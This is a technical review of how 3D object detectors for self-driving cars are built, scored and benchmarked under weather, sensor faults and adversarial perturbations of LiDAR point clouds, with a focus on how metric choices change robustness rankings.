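# Robustness of 3D object detection for autonomous driving under adversarial and natural perturbations

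## How 3D object detectors work and how they are scored

3D object detection finds the objects around a vehicle and gives each one a class and a box that describes its position, size and heading in real-world units. A self-driving car's software uses these boxes to decide when to brake or steer, so the car will not brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. Researchers train and score detectors mostly on recordings from sensors in good working order. Robustness concerns how the boxes change when fog, a knocked sensor or an attacker makes the input differ from those recordings. Understanding robustness results requires knowing how a detector turns measurements into boxes and which rule decides whether a box is correct.

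### What the sensors record

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sweeps laser beams across the surroundings and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. Each sweep produces a point cloud, which is a list of 3D points, usually with the intensity of each reflection. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used driving dataset collected by cars with a 32-beam LiDAR. The sensor turns 20 times a second and measures range to within about 2 cm, out to 70 m. It records up to 1.4 million points a second, or about 70,000 per turn. The number of points on an object falls sharply with distance, from up to 12,000 at 3 m to at most about 100 at 80 m.

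A camera image is a full grid of colour values, 1,600 by 900 pixels on the nuScenes cars. Light from one direction lands on the same pixel however far it has travelled, so the image does not record distance. A small car nearby and a large one further away can fill the same pixels. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, therefore call depth estimation from a single camera an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. A detector has to infer depth from cues such as the usual size of a car.

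Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, tried to measure the difference by keeping the same object outlines in the images and changing the source of the 3D geometry. The system reached a mean average precision (mAP, a quality score from 0 to 1) of 0.183 with depth that a neural network predicted from the images, and 0.298 with the LiDAR points inside the outlines. The sensor may not account for the whole gap, because the LiDAR version also fitted rectangles to the points on vehicles, while the camera version used typical sizes for all objects.

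### One car through a LiDAR detector

PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) is an old detector, but its stages are easy to follow and newer detectors still use most of them. If a car is parked 20 m ahead, the LiDAR returns points only from its rear and perhaps one side, because the laser cannot reach the rest.

PointPillars first divides the ground into squares 0.16 m wide and treats the full-height column over each square as a pillar. It looks for cars up to 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, an area of 220,000 pillars, about 97% of which are empty in a typical scan. A car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide covers roughly 24 by 10 pillars.

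The detector then describes each point with nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset from the average of the points in its pillar (three numbers) and its offset from the pillar's centre (two). A small neural network turns these into 64 learned features. For each feature, the detector keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points, so every pillar is represented by 64 numbers however many points it holds. One stray point can therefore set a feature for the whole pillar.

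The detector puts the pillars back in their places to form a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which a network can process much like an image. The next stage, the backbone, applies convolutions, which are filters that combine each cell with its neighbours. It does this at three successively coarser resolutions and joins the results, so features from the car's rear bumper are combined with features from its doors.

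The last stage is the detection head. PointPillars covers the grid with anchors, template boxes 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high in two orientations. For each anchor the head outputs a score for the class "car" and corrections to the template's position, size and heading. Training sets the target for the position along one axis as

Δx = (x_car − x_anchor) / d, where d = √(width² + length²) of the anchor.

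For the car anchor, d is about 4.2 m. If the real car is half a metre from the anchor, the correct output is about 0.12, and an error of that size moves the box by half a metre. Several anchors near the car usually produce boxes for it. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it too much. This leaves one box with a class and a confidence, such as "car, 0.9".

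Other detectors vary these steps. VoxelNet divides space into voxels, small 3D cells, and runs 3D convolutions over them, which limited it to 4.4 scans a second. SECOND introduced sparse convolutions, which skip the empty cells, and reached 20 scans a second, while PointPillars reached 62. At this stage, PointRCNN (Shi, 2019) separates foreground points from background without a grid, then proposes boxes from the foreground points and refines them. CenterPoint's head drops the anchors and produces a map of likely object centres, whose peaks become boxes. FocalFormer3D's head uses a transformer, a network that weighs all its inputs against one another.

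Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two older and two newer detectors on nuScenes and on Waymo, a larger driving dataset. These are their scores on unmodified data, with mAP in per cent:

| Detector | Grouping of points | Head | nuScenes mAP | Waymo mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | anchors | 35.9 | 58.4 |
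| CenterPoint | voxels | object centres | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | object centres | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | transformer | 70.5 | 71.9 |

Such scores apply to a particular trained model. Caesar and colleagues reported 30.5 for their own PointPillars on the nuScenes test data, and Deniz and Koçyiğit scored the released CenterPoint predictions at 59.6. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little unless both tested the same trained model on the same data.

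### Cameras alone, and cameras with LiDAR

Camera-only detectors are appealing because cameras are cheap, but they have to infer depth from the images. Some process each image separately. SMOKE, for example, locates one keypoint per object and estimates the object's 3D properties there; on a car with several cameras, a further step has to merge the results. Multi-view detectors combine the cameras earlier. DETR3D projects candidate objects from 3D space into the images and collects the features at those pixels, while BEVFormer builds a BEV grid from all the cameras and from earlier frames. Camera-only position errors typically lie along the line of sight. In Deniz and Koçyiğit's camera-only system, range errors grew with distance and object size. In the 2019 nuScenes results, MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry, had an average position error of 0.74 m for the objects it detected, compared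 with 0.52 m for PointPillars.

Fusion detectors use both camera images and LiDAR points. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues group them by where they combine the two inputs. PointPainting adds image information to each LiDAR point and then runs an ordinary LiDAR detector. TransFusion gathers image features for candidate objects, and BEVFusion converts both inputs into BEV grids and merges them. The extra sensor helps on clean data. MVP, which adds points derived from the images to the point cloud, scores 0.670 mAP, compared with 0.596 for the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. All these designs need to know the camera's exact position relative to the LiDAR, called the calibration, to match pixels to points. A calibration error can therefore harm detection even when both sensors work.

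### Three datasets

Most robustness studies start from one of three driving datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test scenes, none recorded at night or in rain. Its annotators drew boxes only around objects in view of the front camera, and its benchmark scores cars, pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes was released in 2019 and has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 40,000 annotated frames and 1.4 million boxes around objects on all sides of the vehicle. Rain falls in 19.4% of its frames, and 11.6% were recorded at night. Its benchmark scores ten object classes. The Waymo Open Dataset is the largest of the three, with 1,150 scenes, 230,000 frames and 12 million boxes according to Song and colleagues.

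The benchmark organisers do not release the labels for the test scenes, so researchers who perturb the input and measure the effect use the validation set. For KITTI, this set usually has 3,769 scenes.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Scoring compares the detector's boxes with the boxes human annotators drew. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects matched by a box. Accepting lower-confidence boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number per class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

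Suppose a detector outputs five boxes for a street with four cars and, in order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth car. KITTI calculates average precision (AP) by finding the highest precision at or above each of 40 evenly spaced recall levels and averaging these values. Here they are 1 for the first 20 levels, 0.75 for the next ten and 0 for the last ten, so AP is 0.69. Confidence affects AP only through the order of the boxes. A disturbance that moves false boxes up the list can lower AP even when the detector still finds every car.

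According to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, a rules page on the site that hosts KITTI, the organisers switched from 11 levels to 40 on 8 October 2019, after *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, 2019) suggested the change. KITTI scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. KITTI also grades objects as easy, moderate or hard by their height in the image and by how much of them is hidden or cut off, and a paper may report scores for any of the three grades.

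### When does a box count as right?

KITTI matches a predicted box to a true box by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they fill together. A car needs an IoU of 0.7, and a pedestrian or cyclist needs 0.5. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the two centres on the ground, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a predicted box for a small object, such as a pedestrian, may not overlap the true box at all even when it is only slightly out of place.

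A predicted box for a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide might be correct except that it sits 0.5 m too far to one side. The predicted and true boxes then share 1.1 m of width and together span 2.1 m, so their overlap is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. This is too low for a match under KITTI's rule, so the result counts as both a false detection and a missed car. The nuScenes rule uses the distance between the centres, which is 0.5 m here. The box matches at the limits of 1, 2 and 4 m but not at 0.5 m, because the distance must be less than the limit. If a disturbance shifted every box of an otherwise perfect detector this way, its AP for cars would fall from 1 to 0 under KITTI's rule and from 1 to 0.75 under the nuScenes rule.

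Under the KITTI rule, the direction of the shift also matters. If the same box is moved half a metre along its length, the overlap is 3.4/4.4, or 0.77, which is enough for a match. The KITTI threshold in effect allows about 0.7 m of error lengthwise but less than 0.3 m sideways. The nuScenes result is the same for both shifts because the centres are 0.5 m apart in each case, so the box meets the three wider limits and just fails the strictest. The nuScenes rule also leaves size and heading out of the match. A box with the right centre but turned by 90 degrees overlaps the true car by only 0.26, yet it counts as a match at all four nuScenes distances.

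The choice of matching rule can reverse the ranking of real detectors. When Caesar and colleagues switched from overlap to centre distance, the camera-based MonoDIS moved ahead of both LiDAR detectors on bicycles. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection*, Ma (2023) applied each dataset's metric to the other and found that the metric was the main reason different kinds of camera detector lead on KITTI and on nuScenes. Accuracy losses on the two datasets should therefore not be compared directly.

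nuScenes accounts for the quality of matched boxes separately, in the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). The released CenterPoint has an mAP of 0.596 and errors of 0.292, 0.255, 0.302, 0.259 and 0.194, which gives an NDS of 0.668. If a disturbance halved its mAP but left the errors on the remaining matches unchanged, NDS would drop by only 22%, to 0.519. A detector can therefore look much more robust in NDS than in mAP.

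### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation, called a corruption in benchmarks, is a change to the input that nobody designed to cause errors, such as fog, sensor noise or a calibration that has drifted. Researchers often simulate corruptions on clean recordings because real recordings of bad weather are scarce. Dong and colleagues point out that the real recordings also come from different cities and sensors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the place.

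An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input designed to make the detector fail while staying within a stated limit, such as how far a point may move. Many attacks use gradients, which measure how quickly the detector's output changes when each input value changes slightly. The attacker uses them to choose which direction to move each point. These attacks require white-box access, meaning access to the detector's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and typically submits altered inputs, observes the resulting boxes and keeps the alterations that work.

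In LiDAR detectors that group points into pillars, a point that crosses the border between two pillars changes the contents of both at once, and the gradient does not capture this jump. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that this is one reason the standard gradient attacks from image research are a poor test of these detectors. They add that the grouping step often removes the noise these attacks produce.

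## What robustness means and how it is measured

Researchers mainly use "robustness" to mean either a detector's average score over many perturbations or its score under the most damaging perturbation within a stated limit. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other. Several measures with similar names also give different rankings of the same detectors.

### Average case and worst case

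Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined both senses for image classifiers. With mAP in place of classification accuracy, the definitions become:

average-case robustness = E_c [ mAP(f, c(X)) ]

worst-case robustness = min over δ in Δ of mAP(f, X + δ)

Here f is the detector and X is the evaluation data. In the average, c is a corruption such as fog, and E_c is the expected value over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. In the worst case, Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as moving every LiDAR point by up to 5 cm. The attacker may choose a different change for each scene.

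Suppose a detector reports a car with 100 LiDAR points at a confidence of 0.9. Moving any one point by 1 cm in its most harmful direction lowers the confidence by 0.005, and the effects of different points add up. An attacker who moves all 100 points this way lowers the confidence by 0.5, to 0.4. If sensor noise instead moves every point by 1 cm in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the confidence typically changes by only about 0.03. Real detectors are not this simple, but the cancellation explains why good results under random noise are weak evidence of robustness to attacks. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a neural network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attack.

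Worst-case robustness guarantees average-case robustness only over the same set of changes. The worst score over a set cannot be higher than the average, so a detector that withstands every shift of up to 5 cm also withstands random shifts of up to 5 cm. But fog deletes some points and adds false ones, which shifts cannot do, and the detector may still miss a car that has lost half its points. A defence that fails in the worst case can also help on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence for image classifiers that attackers had already broken, made classifiers considerably more stable under common perturbations.

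The average is easy to compute once someone has chosen the corruptions. Nobody can try every permitted change to a point cloud, so researchers run an attack and report the score it leaves. That score is an upper limit on worst-case robustness, since a better attack might push it lower. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, report it as a share of the clean score:

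mAP ratio = mAP under attack / clean mAP

Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by the mAP ratio, which is a detector's mAP under attack divided by its mAP on the original data. (Their text has "IoU" in place of mAP, presumably by mistake, since their tables give the mAP ratio.) On KITTI, they attacked SECOND with projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps while keeping each point within a set distance of its original position. With a limit of 7 cm, the mAP ratio was 103.19%. The limit also allows leaving every point in place, so the true worst case cannot be above 100%, and the attack had failed to find it. When they reversed the direction of every shift, the ratio fell to 85.74%, and to 70.80% with a limit of 10 cm. A high mAP ratio may therefore mean that the detector is robust or that the attack is weak.

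The ratio also means little without the perturbation limit. Zhang and colleagues tested shifting points by 0.5 to 10 cm, removing 0.1% to 2% of them, and adding 164 points on KITTI or 500 on Waymo. To compare how visible these changes are, they mainly use the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. It does not measure how hard each attack would be to carry out on a road.

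### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

For the average case, Dong and colleagues built three benchmarks by adding simulated corruptions to the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo validation sets. They defined 27 corruptions in five groups:

| Group | Number | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | LiDAR: fewer points, missing patches, crosstalk from other LiDARs, lost field of view, three kinds of noise; camera: three kinds of noise |
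| Motion | 3 | faulty motion compensation, fast-moving objects, camera motion blur |
| Object | 8 | points within an object's box: fewer points, missing patches, three kinds of noise; the object itself: shear, scaling, rotation |
| Alignment | 2 | camera and LiDAR misaligned in space or in time |

The simulations differ in how closely they follow the physics. For snow, rain and fog, Dong and colleagues altered the LiDAR data using physical models of how weather affects laser pulses, but they altered the camera images with standard image effects. For sunlight, they added strong noise to the LiDAR points in the direction of the sun. For faulty motion compensation, they added small errors to the vehicle's recorded position and rotation, which a LiDAR system uses to correct for the car's movement while the sensor turns. For misalignment in time, they kept the input from one sensor at the previous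 frame.

Each of the 27 corruptions has five severities, which makes 135 versions of the data. KITTI-C includes only 24 of the corruptions. KITTI has no labels outside the front camera's view, so detectors use only the front of the point cloud, and losing part of the field of view is not a useful test. KITTI also lacks the position and time records needed to simulate faulty motion compensation and misalignment in time. Waymo's licence prevents researchers from publishing trained models, so Dong and colleagues trained three detectors themselves on part of the data. They tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C and 10 on nuScenes-C, so the Waymo-C results are the most limited.

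The summary score on nuScenes-C is

mAP_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s mAP(c, s)

where C is the set of corruptions that apply to the detector, |C| is their number and s is the severity. KITTI-C uses the same formula with the AP for one class. The formula gives all corruptions and severities equal weight, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights them by how often they occur. Of the 21 nuScenes-C corruptions that apply to a LiDAR detector, eight change the objects and four are weather. Deformed objects therefore count twice as much as bad weather, however rare they are on real roads.

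Dong and colleagues report that detectors' scores in simulated weather were consistent with their scores in real bad weather, though they acknowledge that a gap remains. Each test also applies only one corruption at a time, while a car on the road may encounter heavy rain and an unusual vehicle at once.

### Robo3D

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a LiDAR-only benchmark with eight corruptions at three severities. Three represent weather, namely fog, snow and wet ground, which weakens reflections from the road until some disappear. Motion blur shifts the points slightly at random. Missing beams represent dust or insects on the sensor, and crosstalk represents interference from other LiDARs. "Incomplete echo" removes points from vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles to represent dark surfaces, which reflect the laser poorly. "Cross-sensor" removes whole beams and thins out the others,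 as if the car had a different LiDAR.

Kong and colleagues also named their test sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. A "nuScenes-C" score can therefore come from 27 corruptions at five severities or from eight corruptions at three severities, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) adds a third set of corruptions to nuScenes for fusion detectors, but uses a different name.

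Robo3D has two summary measures. Its corruption error (CE) compares a detector's errors with those of a baseline:

CE_i = Σ_s (1 − Acc(i, s)) / Σ_s (1 − Acc_baseline(i, s))

Here i is the corruption and Acc is a detection score between 0 and 1. The mean over the eight corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). For detectors the baseline is a version of CenterPoint, whose mCE is 100% by definition, and a lower value is better. The resilience rate (RR) compares a detector only with itself:

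RR_i = Σ_s Acc(i, s) / (3 × Acc_clean)

The mean resilience rate (mRR) is the average of the resilience rate over the corruptions, and a higher value is better. On nuScenes, Kong and colleagues use NDS as the accuracy score (Acc), which can make a detector look more resilient than mAP would.

### Which detector is more robust?

Dong and colleagues' relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of clean accuracy that a detector loses:

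RCE = (mAP_clean − mAP_cor) / mAP_clean

RCE, the mean resilience rate and the mAP ratio are the same fraction written in different ways. If the tests and the score are the same, RCE = 1 − mRR, and the mAP ratio is the equivalent of mRR under attack. The corruption error is different because it depends on the absolute number of errors. The results for CenterPoint and PointPillars on Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C show how much this matters. (Their PointPillars is a weaker trained model than the one in the earlier table.) The last two rows apply Robo3D's formulas to their mAP figures:

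| Measure | CenterPoint | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 59.28 | 27.69 |
| Corrupted mAP | 49.81 | 23.42 |
| mAP points lost | 9.47 | 4.27 |
| RCE | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| Mean resilience rate | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Mean corruption error | 100% | 157% |

PointPillars loses fewer points and a slightly smaller share of its accuracy, but CenterPoint is still more than twice as accurate under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the name Relative Corruption Error for a different measure, the increase in a model's errors divided by the increase in a baseline's errors. If we calculate this from the average losses in the table, with CenterPoint as the baseline, PointPillars scores 45% and appears more than twice as robust.

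Corrupted mAP is more useful for choosing a detector for a car, because it measures how well the detector works in bad conditions. RCE is useful for finding out whether a design change reduced the damage from corruption or only raised accuracy everywhere. Even then, a low RCE can mislead, because a weak detector may find mostly near objects with many points, which are least affected by corruption, and so lose little accuracy.

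The same scores can support opposite conclusions about newer detectors, depending on whether robustness is measured as error under corruption or as the drop from performance on clean data. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests of image classifiers, the mean corruption error fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for the newer ResNet-50, but robustness appeared to decline by their relative measure. On their nuScenes-C benchmark, Kong and colleagues found that corruption errors often fell as detectors became more accurate, but that detectors with a higher NDS were less resilient.

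The size of the loss also depends on giving every corruption equal weight. If the four groups of corruptions that apply to LiDAR detectors were weighted equally instead, faulty motion compensation and fast-moving objects would together make up a quarter of the average, and the RCEs of CenterPoint and PointPillars would both rise from about 16% to 22.4%. The two detectors are nearly tied under either weighting.

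### Why averages do not compare across sensors

Camera noise does not affect a LiDAR detector, so Dong and colleagues leave that test out of its average. On nuScenes-C, 21 corruptions apply to LiDAR detectors, 12 to camera-only detectors and all 27 to fusion detectors. Only eight apply to all three types: the four kinds of weather, fast-moving objects, shear, scaling and rotation. Because the averages cover different corruptions, Dong and colleagues warn against comparing them directly across detector types.

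Two corruptions account for over a third of CenterPoint's loss. A lost field of view reduces its mAP to 20.84, and faulty motion compensation reduces it to 11.02. Without these two, its RCE would be 10.0% instead of 16.0%. Camera-only detectors are not tested on either. The fusion detector BEVFusion is tested on both, but its average also includes camera noise and motion blur, which leave its mAP above 64, compared with 68.45 on clean data. Mild camera corruptions like these lower a fusion detector's average loss but don't affect a LiDAR detector's.

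A fairer comparison uses only the eight shared corruptions:

| Detector | Input | RCE, all that apply | RCE, shared eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | LiDAR and cameras | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 45.3% | 39.5% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between CenterPoint and BEVFusion shrinks from 5.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Even the shared tests are not equally hard for every sensor. Snow at severity 3 is a physical simulation for the LiDAR and an image effect for the camera, and nothing ensures that both represent the same snowfall. Snow reduces BEVFormer's mAP from 41.65 to 5.73, but CenterPoint's only from 59.28 to 55.90. Some of that difference may come from the strength of the image effect. Simulations alone cannot show how much, and recordings from both sensors in the same real snowfall would be a better test.

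### What counts as a successful attack

Papers on attacks often report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of mAP, but they define it in several ways. Suppose a detector finds 80 of a scene's 100 objects on clean data and 40 under attack, all among the original 80. If every object missed under attack counts as a success, the ASR is 60%. If the ASR includes only objects that the detector found on clean data, it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The first definition would give an ASR of 20% even without an attack, because the detector misses 20 objects on clean data.

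More generally, if the detector misses a share m of the objects on clean data and the attack hides a share a of the rest, then

ASR with clean misses = m + (1 − m) × a

ASR without clean misses = a

Including objects missed on clean data in the attack's success rate can reverse the ranking of two detectors. If a detector misses 40% of objects on clean data and loses half of the rest to the attack, the rate is 70%. If another misses 10% and loses 60% of the rest, the rate is 64%. The first detector appears more vulnerable because it missed more objects before the attack, although the attack removes a larger share of the second detector's correct detections.

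In 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues argued that existing studies inflate the ASR by including clean misses, and proposed excluding them. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) had already counted only vehicles that the detector found before the attack. Chandorkar and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the class is still correct but the confidence is below 0.15. They reason that planning software typically ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.10 or 0.15.

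Their own tests suggest that this confidence rule changes little. For the attack that shifts points, the average ASR is 0.702 with a threshold of 0.10 or 0.15, and 0.742 with a threshold of 0.25. On Waymo, their ASR differs from the standard one by at most 0.02 at a threshold of 0.15 and by up to 0.07 at 0.20. The effect of excluding clean misses is less clear from this comparison. If the detectors missed just 4% of objects on clean data, including those misses would add only 0.02 to an ASR of about 50%. The gap also grows with the threshold, so the comparison probably tests the confidence rule far more than the exclusion of clean misses.

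Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, use the name for yet another quantity:

ASR = (clean mAP − mAP under attack) / clean mAP

This ASR is 1 minus the mAP ratio, the same form as RCE. Because false boxes also lower mAP, an attack can have a positive ASR without hiding any object. Cheng and colleagues also restrict which objects count. On KITTI they use only cars with more than ten LiDAR points, which leaves 25,844 of 28,742 labelled cars. Their simulated data has no true boxes, so they take the boxes the detector produced on the clean data and keep those that fit the simulator's car points, which excludes any car the detector missed before the attack.

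Attacks that invent objects, by using a laser or a reflector to add false points, need a different denominator for the attack success rate (ASR). *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, defines the ASR for these attacks as the share of invented obstacles that the detector reports with enough confidence. An ASR of 80% therefore describes a different failure when an attack invents cars than when it hides them, and the rates do not show which failure is more dangerous.

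### Recording how detection fails

Chandorkar and colleagues argue that a single score hides how a detector fails, and they add several measurements for attacks. They count missed objects and falsely detected objects separately. They also report the drop in confidence, because unstable confidence makes boxes flicker from one frame to the next and disrupts tracking. They group pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists into a separate "safety critical" category.

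For objects that the detector still finds, they measure errors in position, size and orientation. Measuring orientation is useful on nuScenes because the benchmark's matching rule ignores it. Planning software uses a vehicle's orientation to predict where it will go, so a car wrongly detected as facing across the road could make the software brake or steer unnecessarily. Orientation was the most sensitive of the three in their tests.

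These errors cover only the objects that the detector still finds under attack. If an attack makes it miss every distant car but not the near ones, the average position error may improve. Chandorkar and colleagues found that CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D placed their remaining boxes fairly accurately under one attack that greatly reduced their mAP. This may reflect which objects they still detected rather than how well they locate objects under attack. Reporting the errors for the same objects before and after the attack would separate the two explanations.

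Chandorkar and colleagues also sort objects by distance: near (within 20 m), middle (20 to 35 m) and far (35 to 50 m). A single overall ASR can hide large differences between distances. In the 2020 tests of adversarial objects, the success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero near the sensor and much higher farther away. A car has less time to react to a near object, so an attack that works at 10 m is more worrying than one that works only at 45 m.

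The remaining two measurements concern the points in an object's box. Chandorkar and colleagues compare the attack success rate with the number of points left in the box after the attack. They also shrink each box to 0.8 of its size and test whether changing the points inside the smaller box has more effect than changing those near the edges. These measurements help explain why a detector fails, but they don't measure how dangerous the failure is.

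### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

AP weights all objects of a class equally, so missing a car straight ahead lowers the score as much as missing a car parked behind the vehicle, though only the first miss is likely to cause a crash. Several researchers have tried to account for this difference in the score.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) evaluates a detector by running a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, on the detector's boxes and then on the true boxes. The more the planned movements differ, the worse the score. The measure gives less weight to errors on distant objects, even though it has no rule about distance or speed. Philion and colleagues also created scenes where their measure disagreed with the standard ones, and people sided with theirs 79% of the time.

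People's judgement of a scene does not test how a detector affects driving. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and measured its driving score and collisions. NDS predicted driving performance better than AP did, and based on the results, the researchers cautioned against relying only on planner-based measures. One difficulty is that such measures depend on the planner. If the planner ignores an object that it should avoid, the detector is not penalized for missing that object.

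Other measures use only the boxes. The USC metric, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it, requires the predicted box to cover the whole object both from the car's viewpoint and from above. A box that is slightly too large is safer than one that leaves a corner of a truck uncovered, even if both have the same IoU. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks this metric against the collision rate in simulations where the car reacts to what it detects. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) changes AP to leave out hidden objects and to match boxes by the distance between their corners, because driving requires knowing where an obstacle's edges are.

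The *Effort-Based* paper argues that most of these scores have no physical meaning for a single error, and it rates each missed or falsely detected object separately. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection, since a lane detection error can change which objects matter. The paper acknowledges that its metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety, because it evaluates only recorded detections.

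The collision rate is the most direct measure, but estimating it precisely takes many trials. *Navigating Threats* gives an example where researchers counted collisions over 10 trials of an attack. If 7 trials ended in a collision, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%, too wide to rank most detectors or defences. A benchmark such as nuScenes-C can test thousands of frames under 135 conditions, but it uses recordings, so a detection error cannot make the car brake late or swerve.

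Neither Dong and colleagues' benchmarks nor Robo3D scores detectors with any of these driving-based measures. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (September 2026) still reports AP for cars on KITTI-C and mAP on nuScenes-C. A 16% loss on either could come mainly from errors on distant parked cars or on vehicles directly in the self-driving car's path.

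## LiDAR detectors under weather, sensor faults and motion

A LiDAR measures the distance to a surface by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Fog can weaken the echo until the sensor no longer registers it, a snowflake can send back a stronger one, and an error in the car's recorded movement can put a correctly measured point in the wrong place. The drop in a detector's accuracy depends on which points change. In published benchmarks, it also depends heavily on how researchers simulated the change, and some of the largest reported drops probably come from the simulation.

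### Fog

Fog droplets scatter and absorb light on its way to the target and again on its way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, add this effect to recordings made in clear weather. They split the power that reaches the sensor into two parts:

P_fog(R) = exp(−2αR₀) × P_clear(R) + P_soft(R)

Here R₀ is the distance to the target, P_clear(R) is the echo the sensor would receive from range R in clear air, and α is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how much the fog weakens light per metre. The factor of 2 appears because the light crosses the fog twice. P_soft is backscatter, the light that droplets in front of the target scatter back to the sensor.

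If the fog's attenuation coefficient α is 0.06 per metre, a driver can see about 3/α, or 50 m. The echo from a car 30 m ahead falls to exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30) = exp(−3.6), or about 2.7% of its strength in clear air. At 10 m the figure is 30%, and at 50 m it is only 0.25%. Fog therefore removes distant objects first, and these have the fewest LiDAR points even in clear air.

Backscatter also adds points. Droplets at distance r contribute in proportion to exp(−2αr)/r², so most of the fog's echo comes from within a few metres of the sensor. If the car's weakened echo is still stronger than the fog's, the simulation keeps the point and lowers its intensity. Otherwise it moves the point to where the fog's echo peaks. A car 30 m away can therefore lose its points, which become false points near the sensor.

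Dong and colleagues used this simulation for all three of their benchmarks, with visibility from about 600 m down to 50 m. On KITTI-C, fog reduced SECOND's AP for cars from 81.59 to 74.10. On nuScenes-C, it reduced CenterPoint's mAP from 59.28 to 43.78. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same fog simulation to KITTI, in a benchmark of 25 corruptions and eight LiDAR detectors. SECOND's AP for cars, averaged over KITTI's three difficulty grades, fell by only 1.6 points, although the thickest fog had a visibility of about 30 m. On KITTI-C, where the fog was thinner, the same average fell by 7.4 points.

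The disagreement is much larger for pedestrians. Four detectors lost an average of 6.3 points in Li and colleagues' fog. On KITTI-C, the pedestrian AP of PV-RCNN, a detector that combines voxels with individual points, fell from 54.49 to 0.67. On Waymo-C, the pedestrian AP of PointPillars fell from 59.13 to 0.92. These scores are averages over five severities, so PointPillars cannot have scored more than 4.6 on Waymo-C even in the lightest fog. At a visibility of 600 m, a target 30 m away still returns 74% of its clear-air echo. Fog that thin should not make nearly every object disappear, so the simulation setup in these tests is a more likely cause than the fog.

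### Rain and snow

Raindrops and snowflakes are fewer and larger than fog droplets, so they affect individual laser beams. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), from the group behind the fog simulation, places snow particles along each laser line and calculates how much of the beam each one blocks. In the simulation, a false point appears when a particle's echo is stronger than the echo from the surface behind it. The method also models how a film of water on a wet road reflects much of the beam away from the sensor, like a mirror.

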